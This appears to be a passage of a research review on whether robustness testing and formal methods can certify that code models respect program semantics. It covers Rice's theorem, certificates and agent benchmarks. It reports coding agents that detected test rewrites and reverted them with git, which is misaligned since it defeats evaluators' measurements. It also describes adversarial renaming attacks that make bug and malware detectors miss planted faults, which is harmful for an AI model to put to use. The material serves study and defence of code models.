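# Can robustness testing certify that a code model respects program semantics, and what do formal methods add?

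## Code models, program semantics and what a certificate is

A code model is a neural network that takes source or binary code as input and returns a label, text or more code. Robustness testing rewrites a program without changing what it does, then checks whether the model's answer changes. Formal methods prove statements about programs mathematically, whereas testing only samples their behaviour. Both address whether a code model's answers depend on what a program does or on how it is written.

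Researchers have built code models for many software development tasks. Defect detectors label a function as faulty or clean. Clone detectors predict whether two pieces of code do the same job. Naming models suggest a name for a function based on its body, repair models write a patch for a bug, and translation models rewrite a program in another language. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, review 45 papers that test such models and sort the models into three kinds. The first kind is networks trained directly on code for one task, such as code2vec, which turns a snippet into a vector and predicts its name. The second is models pretrained on large code collections and then fine-tuned, such as CodeBERT. The third is general-purpose large language models (LLMs), such as GPT-4. The three kinds emerged roughly in that order. According to *SoK*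 (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers on the security of these tools, the shift to pretrained transformers came in about 2020 and LLMs became dominant in 2023.

When renaming a variable changes a model's answer, the effect can be inconvenient or dangerous, depending on how the model is used. If a detector screens code in an automated build pipeline, dangerous code can get through after a cosmetic edit, as Asgari and colleagues warn. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) describes a malicious developer who picks names so that a bug detector misses a planted bug, or so that a malware classifier labels a harmful program as benign. Unstable answers also harm honest users, such as a programmer who relies on a model to explain an unfamiliar code base and gets quite different explanations of nearly identical functions.

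### From code2vec to coding agents

The early attacks date from 2019. That May, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, rewrote code from 204 programmers so that it behaved as before and still looked plausible to a developer. The accuracy of two systems that guess a program's author fell from over 88% to 1%. Yefet and colleagues then used the network's gradients to pick the most damaging variable name. Code2vec predicted "sort" for a Java sorting routine with 98.54% confidence, but after the attack renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted "contains" with 99.97% confidence. Across three architectures, the attack forced some wrong answer up to 94% of the time. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, let the attacker chain several kinds of rewrite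 and trained models to withstand such attacks. These older results come from small networks built for single tasks, so they provide little evidence about current LLMs.

Results for LLMs are less consistent. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, renamed the variables, methods and classes in a Java vulnerability benchmark. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.87 to 0.84, and o3-mini's stayed at 0.86. Wu and colleagues found that misleading variable names generally failed to fool six LLMs, but a function name that declared the code vulnerable or non-vulnerable did fool them, usually into agreeing with the name. Renaming did more harm on other tasks. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), renaming variables lowered accuracy at predicting what a program computes by 4.3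 points on average, but by about 23 for GPT-5.2. In *HEJ-Robust* (2026), renaming local variables cut the success rate of fine-tuned repair models, given ten attempts per bug, by between 50.5% and 57.31%.

More recent tests cover coding agents, in which an LLM explores a repository, edits files and runs tests over many turns. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) rewrote repositories at random. The share of issues that the agents resolved fell by at most 6.7 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses, of 6.0 to 14.4 points, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues from popular projects whose code is probably in the models' training data. Renaming the repository's files and symbols caused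 the largest loss of any single change. On issues more recent than the models, the same treatment did not reduce the number resolved. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from reliance on a memorised repository rather than from an inability to follow the code.

### One function in three versions

A short C function is enough to define the terms. It returns the byte at a given position in a buffer, or −1 if the position is out of range.

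```c
/* P: the original */
int get_byte(const unsigned char *buf, size_t len, size_t idx) {
    if (idx > len) return -1;
    return buf[idx];
}

/* P′: the same function, parameters renamed */
int get_byte(const unsigned char *data, size_t n, size_t i) {
    if (i > n) return -1;
    return data[i];
}

/* Q: the patched function */
int get_byte(const unsigned char *buf, size_t len, size_t idx) {
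    if (idx >= len) return -1;
    return buf[idx];
}
```

A buffer of `len` bytes has positions 0 to `len` − 1. When `idx` equals `len`, the check in P lets the call through and the function reads one byte past the end. P′ has the same fault, and Q repairs it. Suppose a classifier M flags P as defective (M(P) = 1) but passes P′ (M(P′) = 0). Robustness tests check for this kind of failure.

To say that P and P′ "do the same thing" one needs a definition of what a program does. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, treat the meaning of a function as a relation ⟦P⟧ between starting states and final states: the pair (x, o) belongs to ⟦P⟧ if some run of P from x ends in o. Two programs are equivalent if these relations coincide:

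P ≡ P′ if and only if ⟦P⟧ = ⟦P′⟧.

Mahmud and colleagues list what that requires on every input: the two programs must return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same externally observable effects, and either both halt or both run forever. P and P′ meet these conditions because a C compiler doesn't use parameter names once it has worked out what they refer to.

P and Q are not equivalent, because they behave differently when `idx` equals `len`. They do satisfy a weaker relation that Charalambous and colleagues call conditional equivalence, which requires agreement only on inputs where the old version already had a chosen property, here "no read outside the buffer". Most bug fixes aim for something like this. Another weaker relation, partial equivalence, disregards runs that never end, though its definition varies. Charalambous and colleagues require agreement wherever the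 old version terminates, while *Verifying Procedural Programs via Constrained Rewriting Induction* (2014) compares only terminating runs of both programs. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) requires more than equivalence of outputs. It compares a chosen set of variables at the exit point, which is a stronger test than whether any larger program could tell the two apart. A claim that a tool proved two programs equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the relation.

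A transformation t takes a program and a parameter r, such as a list of new names, and returns a program t(r, P). It is semantics-preserving if

t(r, P) ≡ P for every program P and every r that it accepts.

The last clause matters even for renaming. Renaming `idx` to `len` would give two parameters the same name, so the function would no longer compile. If the new name hid a global variable that the body reads, the function would compile but behave differently.

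The perturbation set is the exact collection of variants under discussion:

S(P) = { t(r, P) : r ∈ R },

where R holds the permitted parameters. If R lets the three parameters of `get_byte` take any distinct names from a list of 10,000, then S(P) has about 10¹² members, for a function with two lines in its body. At a thousand answers a second, running the classifier on all of them would take more than thirty years. The set must also be stated precisely. For clone detectors, *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) finds that different ways of building the same family of edit can expose different errors, even at the same places and with the same number of edits.

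### Tests, certificates and soundness

Invariance is the property that everybody would like the classifier to have:

M(P′) = M(P) for every P′ ∈ S(P).

A robustness test searches, randomly or adversarially, for a counterexample, which is a program P′ ∈ S(P) such that M(P′) ≠ M(P). The test is convenient because it doesn't require knowing the right answer for P, only that P and P′ should have the same one. In our example, one run on P′ shows that invariance is false. If the search finds no counterexample, invariance remains an open question unless the search covered all of S(P).

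Invariance concerns individual answers, and average scores can hide changes in them. In the benchmark of Johnson and colleagues, renaming left o3-mini's F1 score unchanged because its recall fell from 0.90 to 0.88 while its precision rose from 0.82 to 0.84. It missed more vulnerable cases but raised fewer false alarms. An LLM can also give different answers to the same input on different runs. M(P) is then a probability distribution, and a single changed answer is weak evidence that the model is not invariant. Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants, and compared the success rates.

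A certificate is a proof that a property holds for a whole perturbation set or a whole distribution of variants. Write Cert(M, P, S) for a procedure that tries to produce one for invariance. The procedure is sound if

Cert(M, P, S) = yes implies M(P′) = M(P) for every P′ ∈ S(P).

If a sound procedure answers "yes", the model is invariant, but it may also answer "no" for an invariant model. A procedure that always answers "no" is sound but useless. In the equivalence checker of Charalambous and colleagues, wrong "no" answers can arise because it replaces the old version of a function with a summary that allows everything the function can do and perhaps some things it cannot. A proof that holds for the summary also holds for the function, but a reported difference may come only from the summary. Soundness also depends on assumptions. For this checker, they include that both versions terminate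 and that the underlying verifier is correct, so the guarantee does not cover a patch that makes a function loop forever.

Some certificates are absolute and others carry a stated probability, which can enter in two places. A procedure may establish that no variant changes the answer, with, say, a 0.1% chance that the procedure itself went wrong. Alternatively, the certified statement may be about a proportion:

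Pr[M(P′) = M(P)] ≥ 0.999, for P′ drawn at random from S(P).

If renamings are drawn uniformly, this still allows a billion bad renamings of `get_byte`. That may be tolerable when colleagues choose names without regard to the classifier, but it gives little protection against someone searching for a bad renaming.

Many certificates include a certified radius, the number of changes up to which the answer provably stays the same. With a radius of one, the certificate for `get_byte` would cover every version with a single renamed parameter. There are only about 30,000 of these, so a deterministic classifier could be tested on all of them, and passing would prove the same result. P′ has three renamed parameters, so it lies outside that radius. In the extreme case where S(P) contains only P, the certificate is trivially true but useless.

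### Three claims in one

"This model respects program semantics" sounds like one claim. It contains at least three, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The variants really are equivalent: P′ ≡ P for every P′ ∈ S(P).
2. The answer is the same on all of them, including those that nobody tried: M(P′) = M(P) for every P′ ∈ S(P).
3. The answer changes when the relevant behaviour changes: if τ(P) ≠ τ(Q), then M(P) ≠ M(Q), where τ(P) is the correct answer to the question that the task asks.

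Testers often assume that the variants are equivalent, or check this with more tests. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations to three projects, whose suites have between 10,060 and 19,917 tests, and every test kept its outcome. They note that this does not prove equivalence, because it covers only the behavior that the tests exercise. For example, a suite that never calls `get_byte` with `idx` equal to `len` gives identical results for P and Q, so by that standard the patch counts as a harmless variant of the bug. A classifier that correctly flags P and passes Q would then fail the robustness test.

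Certificates for neural networks aim to prove invariance over the whole set. Requiring this invariance makes sense when τ depends only on behaviour, as it does for the question whether `get_byte` can read past its buffer. It doesn't make sense for a model that identifies authors, because two students who solve the same exercise may hand in equivalent programs, and the model has to give different answers for them.

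Sensitivity, the third claim, gets less attention in robustness testing, but the other two are easy to satisfy without it. A classifier that flags every function is invariant, so it could be certified for any perturbation set. On pairs like P and Q, it would classify half of the functions correctly but never both functions in a pair. Real detectors also do poorly on such pairs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that Risse and Böhme found leading models unable to distinguish vulnerable functions from their patched versions. On PrimeVul, a benchmark with paired functions, language models rarely judge both members of a pair correctly. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) interprets such results as a sign that the models rely on a function's purpose and overlook the security-critical logic. *PatchCon* (2026) still describes the distinction as challenging, and notes that the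 usual overall metrics do not directly check whether a detector scores the vulnerable version as riskier than the fixed one.

The three listings show the tension between invariance and sensitivity. P′ differs from P in seven identifiers but behaves the same, while Q differs from P in one operator, which removes the vulnerability. A classifier that judges programs by how similar they look will tend to get both comparisons wrong, and training it to ignore small edits may fix the first but make the second worse.

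## Which program equivalences a model can respect

The strongest form of invariance would cover every program equivalent to P, however different its text. Rice's theorem implies that no useful code model can have that property if it always returns an answer. Rice (1953) states the theorem in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive".

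A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program returns for each input. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a nontrivial extensional property. Rice's own paper is about sets of numbers, but the theorem also holds for ordinary source code. *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (2007) proves it for functions in C.

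### Rice's theorem applied to a code model

Suppose that a classifier M meets four conditions:

1. M returns a label for every program.
2. M is computable, so an ordinary computer can run it.
3. The programs come from a Turing-complete language, one that can express every algorithm.
4. M gives the same label to any two programs that compute the same function.

Then M gives every program the same label. Condition 4 makes "M labels this program as defective" an extensional property, and conditions 1 and 2 ensure that running M decides it. By Rice's theorem, the property is therefore trivial, meaning that it holds for every program or for none. The same argument applies to every other label that M might use.

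The proof relies on a program that behaves like A or like B depending on whether another program halts. Let A be a program that loops forever on every input. If M uses more than one label, some program B has a different label from A. Now take any program H that needs no input, and write:

```
T(x):
    run H            # may never finish
    return B(x)
```

If H halts, T computes the same function as B. If H runs forever, T never returns anything, just like A. M therefore gives T the same label as B exactly when H halts, so anyone could use M to find out whether an arbitrary program halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so M cannot exist.

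One might object that nobody asks a defect detector about endless loops. A second construction does without them. Take the faulty `get_byte` (P) and the patched one (Q) from the previous section, and suppose that M flags P and passes Q. Then write:

```
D(buf, len, idx):
    if M(source code of D) == 1:
        return Q(buf, len, idx)    # patched
    else:
        return P(buf, len, idx)    # can read past the end
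```

Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that D can run M on its own source code. If M flags D, then D behaves like Q, which M passes. If M passes D, then D behaves like P, including the read past the end, and M flags P. Either way, M gives two equivalent programs different labels, and its label for D is wrong. D halts on every input because M always returns. So a classifier that always answers can't be invariant even on programs that terminate, unless it gives them all the same label.

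This argument needs only two behaviours. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021) prove a general version in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, showing that no algorithm that always answers can accept every program for one function and reject every program for another. So if a detector that always answers flags every program that computes some malicious function, it must also flag at least one program for every other computable function.

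### Weakening the conditions

Real code models don't meet all four conditions. A context window, for example, limits the length of the programs a model can read. There are finitely many programs up to any length n, so a table of their correct labels exists, and a model that looked up its answers in that table would be perfectly invariant. The program D also matters less here, because it contains a full implementation of M and would usually be far too long for M's context window.

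A table for programs of 1,000 printable characters would have more than 10¹⁹⁷⁷ entries, and no algorithm can build invariant tables that separate P from Q for every length n. If one could, we could test any program p by building a table long enough to include p, P and Q, and checking whether p has the same label as P. This test would accept every program equivalent to P and reject every program equivalent to Q, which the theorem of Baldan and colleagues rules out. No algorithm can recognise invariant tables of every length either, because we could then build the tables by going through all the two-label tables for length n and keeping the first that passes the check and separates P from Q. A particular model with a particular window may still have a proof of its own, but no general method would find it in every case.

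Another option is to restrict the programs. Equivalence is decidable for loop-free code on fixed-width integers, which verification tools treat as vectors of bits, and for hardware circuits without memory. Both have finitely many possible inputs and always finish. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ input pairs, but a solver can often settle equivalence without trying them one by one. A model can be both invariant and useful here, since it could in principle work out the whole input-output table and base its label on that. However, nobody knows an efficient algorithm that decides in every case whether two circuits agree. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* describes how Borchert and Stephan began looking for counterparts of Rice's theorem for Boolean circuits, with computational difficulty in place of undecidability.

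Even very simple programs can fall outside this decidable class. Baldan and colleagues study flowcharts whose only commands set a variable to zero, copy a variable, or copy it and add one. The only tests check whether a variable equals another variable or a constant. With loops and unbounded integers, these flowcharts are Turing-complete, so no algorithm can decide for all of them whether a given point is reachable.

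A promise that every submitted program terminates helps only if the model may run for as long as the programs do. Under that promise, a tool could run each program on a few fixed inputs and choose a label from the outputs. Equivalent programs would then get the same label, but the tool would never answer if a program ran forever on one of those inputs. A neural network with a fixed amount of computation can't follow this strategy for programs that need more. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) similarly notes that an algorithm can decide whether a program halts within a time limit, but not if the algorithm must itself finish within that limit. Sampling an LLM's answers at random doesn't help either, because the LLM's most probable label is computable and the theorem applies to that label.

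The most practical change is to let the model abstain. Many static analysers, which inspect code without running it, answer "yes" only when they have a proof and otherwise report that they can't tell. Such a tool can be sound, but its abstentions can't be invariant, because Rice's theorem still applies when "don't know" counts as one more label. An invariant model would give the same answer for every program.

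Baldan and colleagues prove a sharper result, that a sound verifier for a nontrivial extensional property must fail to confirm at least one program for every computable function. The set of programs it does not confirm is decidable, because the verifier always answers. This set also contains every program without the property, so it contains all the programs for at least one function. By their theorem, any decidable set that does so contains at least one program for every computable function. For example, if a verifier confirms that Q returns −1 whenever `idx` equals `len`, somebody can write a program equivalent to Q that the same verifier does not confirm. An abstention therefore does not establish anything about what the program computes.

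### A ladder of narrower relations

A useful model that always answers can respect only part of full program equivalence. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (Moyen and Simonsen, 2017) orders equivalence relations by how many programs they treat as the same. At the bottom, each program is equivalent only to itself, and at the top, all programs are equivalent. By Rice's theorem, the only decidable relation at or above "computes the same function" is the one at the top. Many relations below "computes the same function" are decidable.

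| Relation | Example of a change it permits | Can an algorithm decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | None | Yes |
| Consistent renaming | `idx` becomes `i` throughout, without clashes | Yes, by resolving names |
| Reordering of independent statements | Swapping assignments to two local variables | Yes, given a fixed cautious rule for "independent" |
| Any chain of rewrites from a fixed list | `idx > len` becomes `len < idx` | Depends on the list |
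| Same function and same order of running time | One merge sort replaces another | No |
| Same function | Merge sort replaces insertion sort | No |

Renaming is the easiest useful equivalence for a model to respect. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) note in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* that syntactic analysis can determine whether two programs differ only by renaming, although general equivalence is undecidable. A model can respect renaming by construction if a preprocessor first replaces every local name with a standard one. However, a Python program can look up a name as a string while it runs, so even a consistent renaming may change its behaviour.

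Reordering is harder because whether two statements are independent is partly a semantic question. The statements `*p = 1;` and `*q = 2;` can safely be swapped if the two pointers refer to different locations, but no algorithm can always tell whether they do. Treating doubtful pairs as dependent makes the relation decidable but excludes some harmless reorderings.

A single step from a fixed list of rewrites can be easy to recognise even when a chain of steps is not. Moyen and Simonsen construct two relations, each decidable with very little memory, whose combination is undecidable. In a Turing machine's computation, one relation links step n to step n + 1 when n is even, and the other when n is odd. Neither relation alone can follow the computation for more than one step, but a chain that alternates between them can follow all of it, and reaches a special final state exactly when the machine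 halts. These relations connect machine states, so the result doesn't show that any particular list of C rewrites has this problem. If a list does, it has no computable canonical form, because comparing canonical forms would decide whether a chain of rewrites connects two programs. A model could still be invariant under such a list by also treating some programs that the list doesn't connect as the same.

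Testers often limit the number of rewrites instead. "At most k rewrites apart" is a good way to define a perturbation set around one program, but it is not an equivalence relation, because two programs that are each k rewrites from a third may be 2k rewrites from each other. A model that gave the same answer within one rewrite of every program would give the same answer along every chain of rewrites, however long. Certifying that the answer stays the same within a given radius of one program is a much weaker and more attainable guarantee.

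Bounded agreement, which falls outside the ladder, relates two programs if they give the same results on all inputs up to some size within some number of steps, with "out of time" counted as a result. An algorithm can decide this by running both programs on each of those inputs. But the relation also treats programs as equivalent when they differ only on larger inputs, and it may separate two equivalent sorting programs if the slow one runs out of time where the fast one finishes. For `get_byte`, a tiny bound is enough to separate P from Q, because when `len` and `idx` are both zero, P reads past the end and Q returns −1.

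Several "intensional" versions of Rice's theorem, which take into account how a program computes its result, rule out a compromise just below full equivalence, such as a relation that also requires similar running times. According to Baldan and colleagues, Asperti proved one for sets of programs closed under both input-output behaviour and asymptotic complexity, which is how fast running time grows with the input. The two researchers who studied the lattice later extended the theorem to a wider range of equivalence relations. Their version requires only that a set contain all programs of one equivalence class and none of another.

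Baldan and colleagues give the example of sorting, where insertion sort takes time proportional to n² in the worst case and merge sort takes time proportional to n log n. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts in time proportional to n log n, or even whether its running time stays below some multiple of n log n. Abstention has the same limits as before. For example, a sound verifier of cubic lower bounds will fail to recognise some programs that take exponential time. So a model that predicts complexity and always answers can't be invariant over all programs with the same function and complexity unless it gives every program the same answer. These limits don't rule out invariance under renaming or other decidable rewrites of the text.

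### Which tasks are semantic

A relation that a model can respect may still be the wrong one for the task. Write P ~ P′ if the chosen relation holds between P and P′, and τ(P) for the correct answer, as before. An invariant model can be right about every program only if

P ~ P′ implies τ(P) = τ(P′).

A task is semantic if this holds when ~ is program equivalence. Several standard tasks for code models are doubtful cases.

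Method naming is one. Consider two functions:

```c
int f(int dollars) { return dollars * 100; }
int f(int metres)  { return metres * 100; }
```

Two functions that differ only in the name of a parameter are equivalent, yet good names for them could be `to_cents` and `to_centimetres`. A model that is invariant under renaming can't get both right, because the parameter name is the only evidence of what the number means. But a new variable name shouldn't make a model call a sorting routine "contains", as it did in the attack by Yefet and colleagues. A good naming model would use variable names as evidence but give more weight to what the code does, and requiring invariance under every renaming doesn't capture that.

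A program's input-output function does not determine its running time, since two sorting algorithms can return the same output but take different amounts of time. Replacing one with the other to test a complexity predictor may therefore change the correct answer.

Detecting memory-safety faults in C is a semantic task only if the definition of program behaviour includes out-of-bounds accesses as observable events. The C standard does not define what happens when a program reads outside an object, and this "undefined behaviour" leaves the compiler free to do anything. If the buffer holds exactly `len` bytes and the compiler can establish this, it may turn P into Q. The two agree on every input for which P has defined behaviour, and any result, including −1, is acceptable for the remaining inputs. A legal compiler optimisation can therefore remove the vulnerability and change the correct label.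 Anyone who generates variants with an optimising compiler should check whether the fault survives before expecting the model to give the same answer.

A bug in dead code raises a different problem. Suppose a programmer adds this line to Q:

```c
if (len != len) return buf[len];
```

The condition is never true, so the new function is equivalent to Q and can't read past the buffer. Its behaviour is safe, but a reviewer might still want a warning because a later edit to the condition could make the faulty read reachable. Labelling by behaviour requires knowing which code is dead, and no algorithm can determine this for all programs. If the label depends on the text instead, inserting or deleting dead code can legitimately change it. Both choices are defensible, but a benchmark has to choose one before its invariance scores can be interpreted.

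### Sensitivity and the swapped identifiers

By Rice's theorem, a classifier that always answers can respect semantic equivalence, the last relation on the ladder, only if it gives every program the same answer. Any useful classifier that always answers must therefore treat some equivalent programs differently.

Perfect sensitivity is also impossible. Miceli Barone and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find, for every pair of inequivalent programs, an input on which they differ, even though such an input must exist. If both programs halt on some input with different outputs, a search that runs long enough will find it. The impossible cases are those where, on every input that separates the two programs, one returns a value and the other runs forever.

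Language models have failed at much easier cases. The 2023 study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues is a good example of a situation where a model should have changed its answer and didn't. It starts from a legal but unusual line of Python:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

After this line, `len` prints its argument and `print` returns a length. A function that should print the length of `x` must now contain `len(print(x))`, and the familiar `print(len(x))` is wrong. The model must therefore be equivariant, meaning that when names change their meaning in the prompt, the generated code changes to match. A model that ignored the first line would be very stable but would get every example wrong.

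The researchers took 1,000 functions from Python repositories on GitHub. Each had a description and used at least two built-in functions. The researchers added a line at the top that swapped two of these built-ins, then compared the probability each model gave to two versions of the function's body. One was the original, which the swap had made incorrect, and the other was corrected by exchanging the two names. Every model in this experiment gave the incorrect body the higher probability every time, so accuracy was 0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The margin grew with model size in Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3 families but changed little in the CodeGen models, which specialise in code. Each family had only a few sizes, so these trends are less certain than the failure itself.

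A model trained to imitate GitHub might give the familiar body a higher probability simply because such swaps are so rare there, which is not quite the same as misjudging the program. Asking chat models directly which of the two versions was correct largely answers this objection. Two Claude models were right in 10 to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in fewer than 4%.

Some later models do no better. Miceli Barone and colleagues (2025) report 1.65% for GPT-4o mini and 2.80% for GPT-4.1 nano. They also trained models on a game in which one model changes a program's behaviour and another has to find an input that exposes the change. The game trains sensitivity directly, but it raised GPT-4o mini only to 5.35% and didn't help GPT-4.1 nano.

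DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, reached 94.0% in the same paper, although only on a tenth of the test set because of the cost. With so few examples, the true rate could be several points higher or lower, but the gap to the other models is far too large to be chance. Asking ordinary models to think step by step had a much smaller effect, raising GPT-4.1 nano to 14.35% and GPT-4o mini only to 1.90%. The 2023 result is thus poor evidence about current reasoning models. The accompanying claim that larger models alone would not solve the problem has held up better, since R1 differs from the earlier models in its training and in how long it reasons, as well as in size.

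## What a passed robustness test establishes

A passed robustness test is harder to interpret than a failed one, where the tester can point to the variant that changed the answer. What a pass establishes depends on how many variants the tester tried and how the tester chose them. The same model can pass under one way of choosing variants and fail under another.

### An adversary with k moves

Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a demanding form of test. Their k-adversary is a search procedure that applies k transformations one after another, each with the parameters that do the most damage. If "leave the program alone" is on the list of transformations, it can also use fewer than k. Write q for one choice of transformations and parameters, q(P) for the resulting variant, and Qᵏ for all choices of length k. The adversary looks for

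max L(w, q(P), y) over all q ∈ Qᵏ.

Here w stands for the model's weights, y for the correct answer and L for the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. The loss rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answer, so it measures progress even before the model's answer changes.

The search has two stages. An outer loop goes through the possible sequences of transformations and applies each one with its parameters left blank. For `get_byte`, a sequence that renames `idx` and inserts dead code leaves two blanks:

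```c
int get_byte(const unsigned char *buf, size_t len, size_t BLANK1) {
    if (0) { int BLANK2 = 0; }
    if (BLANK1 > len) return -1;
    return buf[BLANK1];
}
```

An inner search then fills the blanks using the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each number in the input changed slightly. The network receives each token as a vector v, with a 1 in the position for that token and 0 everywhere else. The attack puts a placeholder in the blank, computes v′ = v + η∇ᵥL with step size η, and inserts the token with the largest entry in v′. One gradient computation therefore ranks every name in the vocabulary, whereas trial and error would need a separate run for each name.

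The ranking is only approximate. The gradient describes small changes to v, and replacing one token with another is a large change, so the top-ranked name may not be the most damaging. The outer loop is also incomplete, because eight transformations give 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of length five and Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried only a random sample. They also prove that finding the exact maximum is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient method that works in every case almost certainly doesn't exist. Their proof uses an artificial loss function, and a particular network may be easier to analyse. Still, this kind of attack can find nothing even when a damaging variant exists.

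### Random, query-based and gradient-guided searches

The gradient attack needs the model's weights, but many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns answers, so outside testers have to work from those. An evolutionary search, for example, keeps a pool of variants, makes small random edits to them and retains the ones that lower the model's confidence in its original answer. Random sampling picks each variant without using earlier answers. The simplest tests, which Asgari and colleagues call one-pass in their review, apply a rewrite once and record the result. A pass after 100 queries is much weaker evidence than a pass after 100,000, and Asgari and colleagues urge testers to report how many queries they made, how many tokens they changed and how long the search ran.

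Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran random and gradient-guided searches over the same transformations, so their results show how much the choice of search matters. The table below covers code2seq, which predicts a Java method's name from its body and had an F1 score of 41.4 on unmodified code.

| Transformation | F1 points lost, random parameters | F1 points lost, gradient-guided parameters |
|---|---|---|
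| Rename a local variable | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Add dead code | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Wrap the body in try/catch | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Insert a print statement | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Unroll a while loop | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A tester who renamed local variables at random would have reported no loss. The two searches give the same result for loop unrolling because that rewrite has no parameter to choose.

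Random tests can also fail to separate a stronger model from a weaker one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained some models on randomly chosen variants and others on gradient-chosen ones, and both kinds held up about equally well against random searches. Against the gradient-guided search, the gradient-trained model in one pair scored 32.0 and the randomly trained one 27.5. Random searches can miss this difference because they rarely find the few names that do the most harm. That reason applies generally, although the exact gaps are specific to small, old networks.

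### One failure against 10¹⁸ variants

One failure refutes invariance, but passing a test doesn't rule out failure on untried variants, and there can be far too many variants to try them all. For a function with six identifiers and 1,000 candidate names for each, there are 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ ways to choose the names, and ruling out duplicates removes only about 1.5% of them. A test of a million variants covers one trillionth of the set. If one variant in a million makes the model fail, there are a trillion such variants, yet a test of a thousand random draws has a 99.9% chance of missing them all.

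Exhaustive testing is practical only for variants close to the original program. If the model gives a thousand answers a second, checking every variant with one changed name takes six seconds. Two changed names give about 15 million variants, which take four hours, and three give 20 billion, which take nearly eight months. Checking the full set, in which all six names can change, would take about 32 million years. If a deterministic model passes an exhaustive test of up to two changed names, the result is a proof with a certified radius of two. Sampling more distant variants cannot extend that radius to six.

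A pass can still be good evidence, depending on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. If a gradient attack breaks most comparable models within a minute and fails on a new one, the new model is probably harder to break with that attack, though another kind of search may succeed.

### Coding agents on rewritten repositories

Mahmud and colleagues used random sampling to test coding agents. They took 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark of 731 issues. They tested four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5), each inside two scaffolds, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. The scaffolds were OpenCode and the simpler mini-SWE agent. Across the two benchmarks, this gave 16 configurations.

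To make a variant, a program drew three of the 14 transformations at random and applied them at 70% of the possible places in the files that a correct fix has to edit and in other randomly chosen files. The transformations typically targeted about 7 to 8% of the source lines. Two of the 14 added dead code containing a word from the issue description, so that an agent searching for that word would find the wrong place, as Opus 4.5 did in one run.

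As described earlier, each agent had only one run on each of its 20 variants. Running it several times on fewer variants might seem more careful, but it gives a worse estimate of the average success rate. Suppose the budget is R runs, with K runs on each variant. The variance of the estimate is

(Kσ² + ν) / R,

where σ² measures how much the true success rate differs between variants and ν is the average random variation between runs on the same variant. The variance grows with K, so K = 1 is best. For example, suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the variants and 50% of the time on the rest. Twenty runs on 20 variants then have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and 20 runs on a single variant have one of about 22. The price of this design is that one run says almost nothing about that particular variant, so the test can detect a lower average but can't identify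 the variants responsible.

The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, including the 6 significant falls already mentioned. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 comparisons at the 95% level, so the effect is real, though small. The confidence intervals apply only to these 54 tasks, because Mahmud and colleagues resampled the runs and kept the tasks fixed.

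Results in one configuration poorly predicted results in another. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the smallest drop among the four models, but 5.5 points in OpenCode, the largest. Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent lost 1.8 points on Verified and 6.7 on Pro, the largest drop in the study. Three tasks account for roughly two-thirds of that 6.7-point drop; they fell by nearly 40 points each on average, while most of the other 23 changed little. With 20 runs per condition, the study could detect only swings of about 25 points or more on a single task. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of task and configuration showed a significant change, no more than chance would produce. A team that tests its agent on one project therefore learns little about its robustness on another project, or on the same project in a different scaffold.

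Success rates also miss some effects. On SWE-bench Verified, even successful runs cost between 4.0% and 22.9% more on rewritten code. Some agents also avoided the test by undoing the changes. When a repository contained too many decoys, agents often noticed and reset it with git, so Mahmud and colleagues limited how many files could receive them. Despite this limit, MiniMax found the rewrites in the latest commit during one run and reverted them before finishing its fix. If such a run succeeds, it counts as a pass, although the agent has solved the original task and not the variant.

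Mahmud and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds on the damage because nobody chose these variants to be harmful. An adversary who used the agent's results to pick each new variant could do more damage.

### Accuracy can rise while correct answers are lost

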